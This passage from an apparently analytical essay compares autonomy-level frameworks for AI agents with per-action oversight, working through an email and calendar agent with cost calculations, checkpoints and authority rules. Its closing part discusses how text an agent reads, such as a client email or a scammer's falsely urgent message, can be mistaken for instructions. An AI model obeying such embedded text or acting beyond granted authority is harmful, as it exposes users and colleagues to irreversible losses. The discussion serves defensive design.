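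The proposed test for assigning levels has a more basic problem. It measures how much help an agent needs, which is largely a matter of capability, when the framework was supposed to measure how much user involvement the agent's developers chose. In the test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it doesn't reach a chosen success rate, a person gives it more and more help until it does, and the amount of help determines its level. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks alone, 85% with approvals and 95% with consultation. The same agent is level 5 if the required rate is 70%, level 4 if it is 80% and level 3 if it is 90%. A better test would record when the agent stops for the user in ordinary operation, including on tasks it could finish alone.

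### One level for the agent or a decision for each action

Many of the other fixed scales borrow from driving automation. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the car industry's levels for agents. An agent does a single automated task at level 1, a range of tasks at level 2, and everything without oversight at level 5. Their scale combines how much the agent can do with how little people supervise it, which Feng and colleagues wanted to avoid. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) has a similar scale from 0 to 5, with the agent leading and people supervising from level 3. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) uses only three levels for medicine. A clinician confirms every decision at the first level and reviews the agent's output before any clinical action at the second. No current system fully reaches the third.

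*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework from a large enterprise, uses two five-level scales, one for what an agent can do and one for what it may do. An agent's assessed capability informs its permitted level but doesn't determine it. The framework also gives the best practical reason for fixed levels, which is that a big company needs one vocabulary that reviewers can use across very different applications. Five levels seemed enough to separate the important cases while remaining manageable.

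An autonomy level is less convincing as a description of a whole product. *ASTELD* (2026) classifies eight agent platforms on six axes, only one of which is autonomy and human control. Some of its entries are ranges because people configure the same platform differently.

Companies that build agent platforms tend to set oversight action by action. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asked for confirmation before actions with consequences outside the browser, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask the user to approve an action or return control so that the user can change its details. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject each use of a tool, according to rules the developer sets. Singapore's technology regulator recommends requiring human approval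 for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything the user has marked as off limits.

The argument for varying autonomy by action is that the same agent does both trivial and dangerous things. A single level low enough for the dangerous ones causes approval fatigue over the trivial ones. For this reason, Microsoft has argued that people should review only uncertain or high-impact actions. Some developers also favour graduated autonomy, in which an agent needs fewer approvals as it proves reliable.

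*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) offers a theory, based partly on mixed-initiative research, of how an agent could decide on each action without being told to act. The theory concerns assistants that follow a user's day and must judge whether a situation calls for any action. In one example, an assistant notices a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of messages about a school event, and an alert that the user hasn't moved for hours. It should report the warning first, but the health alert can wait for a pause, and a summary of the school messages can come later. The order would change if the messages said that a child was on the way to hospital.

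His agent makes the decision in two steps. First, each of its standing commitments, such as "protect my deadlines", gets a score for how ready it is to become behaviour, and the score has to pass a threshold. The threshold rises with risk, uncertainty and the cost of interrupting, and falls with urgency. This resembles LookOut's threshold, but passing it only means that the agent should make a decision, which may be to wait or do nothing. In the second step, the agent picks the best option from those it has permission for:

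chosen behaviour = the permitted behaviour with the highest value in this situation

LookOut's calculation had no separate term for permission. In Ferreira's theory, the system can't choose an action outside the permitted set, however valuable it looks. Ferreira leaves the value function to whoever builds the system and reports no experiment, so the theory organises the problem but doesn't solve the old difficulty of finding good numbers.

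A fixed level of autonomy can be combined with separate decisions about each action if the level is treated as a maximum. A company can decide that no agent in its finance department goes above level 4 and still let each agent treat a draft differently from a payment. Feng and colleagues' level 4 allows this, since the user can specify which actions need approval.

### An email and calendar agent

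This example uses invented numbers. A woman who runs a small team uses an agent for her email and calendar. It is 1:30, and she is on calls until 3:00. Her rules let the agent write drafts and move internal meetings, but it needs her approval to send anything to clients. The rules don't cover deleting archives. Assume that a minute of anyone's time is worth $1.

| Action | Chance the agent is right | Loss from a mistake | Can someone undo it? | Will she answer, and read the request? | Decision |
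|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply | 70% | $0.50 | Yes, completely | No request needed | Act |
| Move an internal meeting | 85% | $20 | Yes, but colleagues lose time | Not properly before 3:00, then very likely | Postpone |
| Send a price to a client | 95% | $2,000 | No | Yes, because such requests are rare | Ask |
| Delete a project archive | 98% | $50,000 | No | She would answer, but she can't judge the contents | Hand over |

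Suppose a draft has a 70% chance of being useful and the user's time is worth $1 a minute. A useful draft saves the user four minutes, and a useless one takes half a minute to discard, so writing it is worth 0.7 × $4 − 0.3 × $0.50 = $2.65. If a question takes half a minute to answer, asking first is worth 0.7 × $4 − $0.50 = $2.30, so the agent should write the draft without asking.

The user's meeting tomorrow at ten clashes with a new call. If the agent moves the meeting now, there is a 15% chance that the move is wrong, which would send four colleagues two rounds of notices at a cost of $20, so the expected loss is $3. Interrupting the call she is on now to ask her would cost $5. If the agent waits until 3:00, asking costs $0.50 and the delay costs about $1, because her colleagues have less time to rearrange their morning. Waiting is best, at a total of about $1.50. If she still hasn't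 answered by the end of the day, the agent can move the meeting, because she gave it that authority in advance. If the meeting were in twenty minutes, the agent should move it at once, because the expected loss of $3 is less than the $5 cost of interrupting her.

The client wants a price by five. If the agent sends its message without asking, the expected loss is 0.05 × $2,000 = $100. Suppose she spends a minute on the request after her calls and catches 80% of mistakes. Asking then costs $1 + 0.2 × $100 = $21. Even if she caught only 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, asking would cost about $87, which is still less than $100. The request should show the recipient and the exact price, because a mistake in either could cause the loss.

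Deleting the archive would save $10 in storage. By the formula used for LookOut, the agent would have to be more than 99.98% sure ($50,000 ÷ $50,010) that nobody needs it. Asking the user for permission wouldn't help much, because she has never opened the archive and would probably judge it by its name. The agent should leave the decision to the person responsible for the company's records and give them a list of what the archive contains and who last used it, rather than a prepared deletion that they can approve with one click.

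The agent is most confident about the archive, which it should leave alone, and least confident about the draft, which it should simply write. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the user is close to an observer for drafts and an approver for client email, while neither she nor the agent should be making the decision about the archive. No single level therefore describes this agent well. Knowing the name of an action isn't enough to set its level either, because writing a draft in a document that the client could open would be much closer to sending it.

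### Where the older calculation doesn't transfer

The example is easier than real work, partly because each action had a short list of outcomes. LookOut could also list its options in advance, but an agent told to "sort out the client's complaint" could apologise, offer a refund, blame a supplier or ring a colleague, and word each of these in countless ways, so nobody can assign a utility to every option. Kaur and colleagues add that an agent can have well-calibrated confidence within a task it has misunderstood. It might be 95% sure which of three meeting times a client prefers when the client wants to cancel the contract. Acting early can also hide the mistake, because once the agent books the meeting and files the email away, perhaps nobody will look at the complaint again.

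The best available reply is to limit what the agent can do while the task is still unclear. Kaur and colleagues borrow an idea from workplace research, in which a job has a core of fixed duties, a surrounding zone where initiative is welcome because mistakes can be corrected, and an outer edge beyond which initiative becomes overreach. An agent could draft freely in the middle zone and show the user its plan before going further. Ferreira adds that when two permitted actions would both do the job adequately, the agent should prefer the one that changes less, uses fewer resources and is easier to reverse. This rule stops the agent from reorganising the whole account when the client asked for a corrected invoice. But someone still has to define "adequately", and a plan based on a misreading of the complaint may look sensible to a busy user.

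A long task can fail even when each step passes its own threshold. If each step is 99% likely to be right and the errors are independent, a task of 100 steps has a 37% chance of containing no error. Steps that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination, as in the earlier case of an agent that sent an auditor a file it had built from raw invoices.

Checking an agent's work at points where it can still be undone reduces how much the agent has to redo after an error. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of error, and every check catches any error and sends the agent back to the previous check. With only one check, at the end, the agent needs 2.7 attempts on average, or about 273 steps. With a check every 20 steps, each block has an 82% chance of being error-free, and the agent finishes in about 122 steps on average. Real checks miss some errors, so the actual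 reduction in steps is smaller. Google Cloud has recommended a similar approach, in which software groups an agent's actions and can reverse each group as a unit. This works for code and calendars but not for an email that has already been sent, so the agent also needs a check immediately before any step it can't reverse.

The calculation also needs probabilities, which agents often estimate badly. A designer can reduce the damage by working out how wrong the estimate would have to be before the decision changed:

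| Action | The decision changes if the agent's true chance of being right is |
|---|---|
| Draft a reply | Below 11%, when it should do nothing |
| Move a meeting | Above 92.5%, when it should act at once |
| Send a price to a client | Above 99.94%, when it could send without asking |
| Delete an archive | Above 99.98%, when the sum would favour deletion |

Only the decision about the meeting depends much on the exact estimate, and a mistake there does little harm. The other decisions would be the same even if the estimate were far off. The agent's record could eventually replace its stated confidence, as supporters of graduated autonomy propose, but for serious actions this takes a very long time. To be 95% sure that its true error rate on client prices is below 0.06%, the agent would have to get about 5,000 prices in a row right, with the user checking each one. A good record on drafts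 wouldn't count, because drafting and pricing can go wrong for different reasons. Graduated autonomy therefore suits frequent actions where mistakes cause small losses, and it gives little reason to relax the rules that guard against rare disasters.

The older formulas mostly add up what matters to the user, so it's easy to leave out harm to other people. In the meeting example, most of the loss fell on the user's colleagues. If the agent had counted only her own time, moving the meeting at once would have seemed to have no downside. A designer can include other people's losses in the sum, as the example did, but some harms shouldn't be allowed whatever the benefit. The user might approve an email that explained a delay by mentioning a colleague's illness, but her approval wouldn't make it acceptable.

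For cases like this, Ferreira proposes that the agent may do only what every party with a binding limit allows. If the user, her employer and the law each set limits, the agent can't take an action that breaks any of them. The proposal handles firm prohibitions well but doesn't settle ordinary conflicts of preference, such as whose morning to disrupt. Ferreira says that those need an explicit rule but doesn't supply one. The proposal also protects the colleague only if somebody has written down a limit on her behalf.

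The last difficulty is that an agent may lack the authority to act even when it is nearly sure the user would agree, as with the unanswered questions in Electric Elves. Authority also affects what counts as an instruction. If the client's email says "please ask your assistant to delete our old files", the agent has learned what the client wants but hasn't been instructed to do it.

In Ferreira's theory, a message is an instruction only if it comes from an authenticated person with authority over the agent, tells the agent to do something, and calls for action now. The agent treats any other message as evidence about the situation. In one of his examples, an agent hears a colleague ask its user for a revised report by Friday, and the user agrees. The agent may reserve time in her calendar and start a draft, but it can't send the report. An agent that passes work to a second agent can grant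 only authority it has itself, so permissions can shrink but not grow along the chain.

Language models can mistake text they read for orders, so a rule that exists only in the agent's instructions is weak protection. Ferreira puts the final check in separate software that the agent can't change through learning, which is probably the right choice. For the email agent, this could mean that the mail server blocks any message to a client unless the user has given fresh approval. Ferreira acknowledges that a scammer can still lower the agent's threshold for acting by making an email sound urgent enough. The server would then block the reply unless the user approved it, which she might do if the same false urgency had convinced her.
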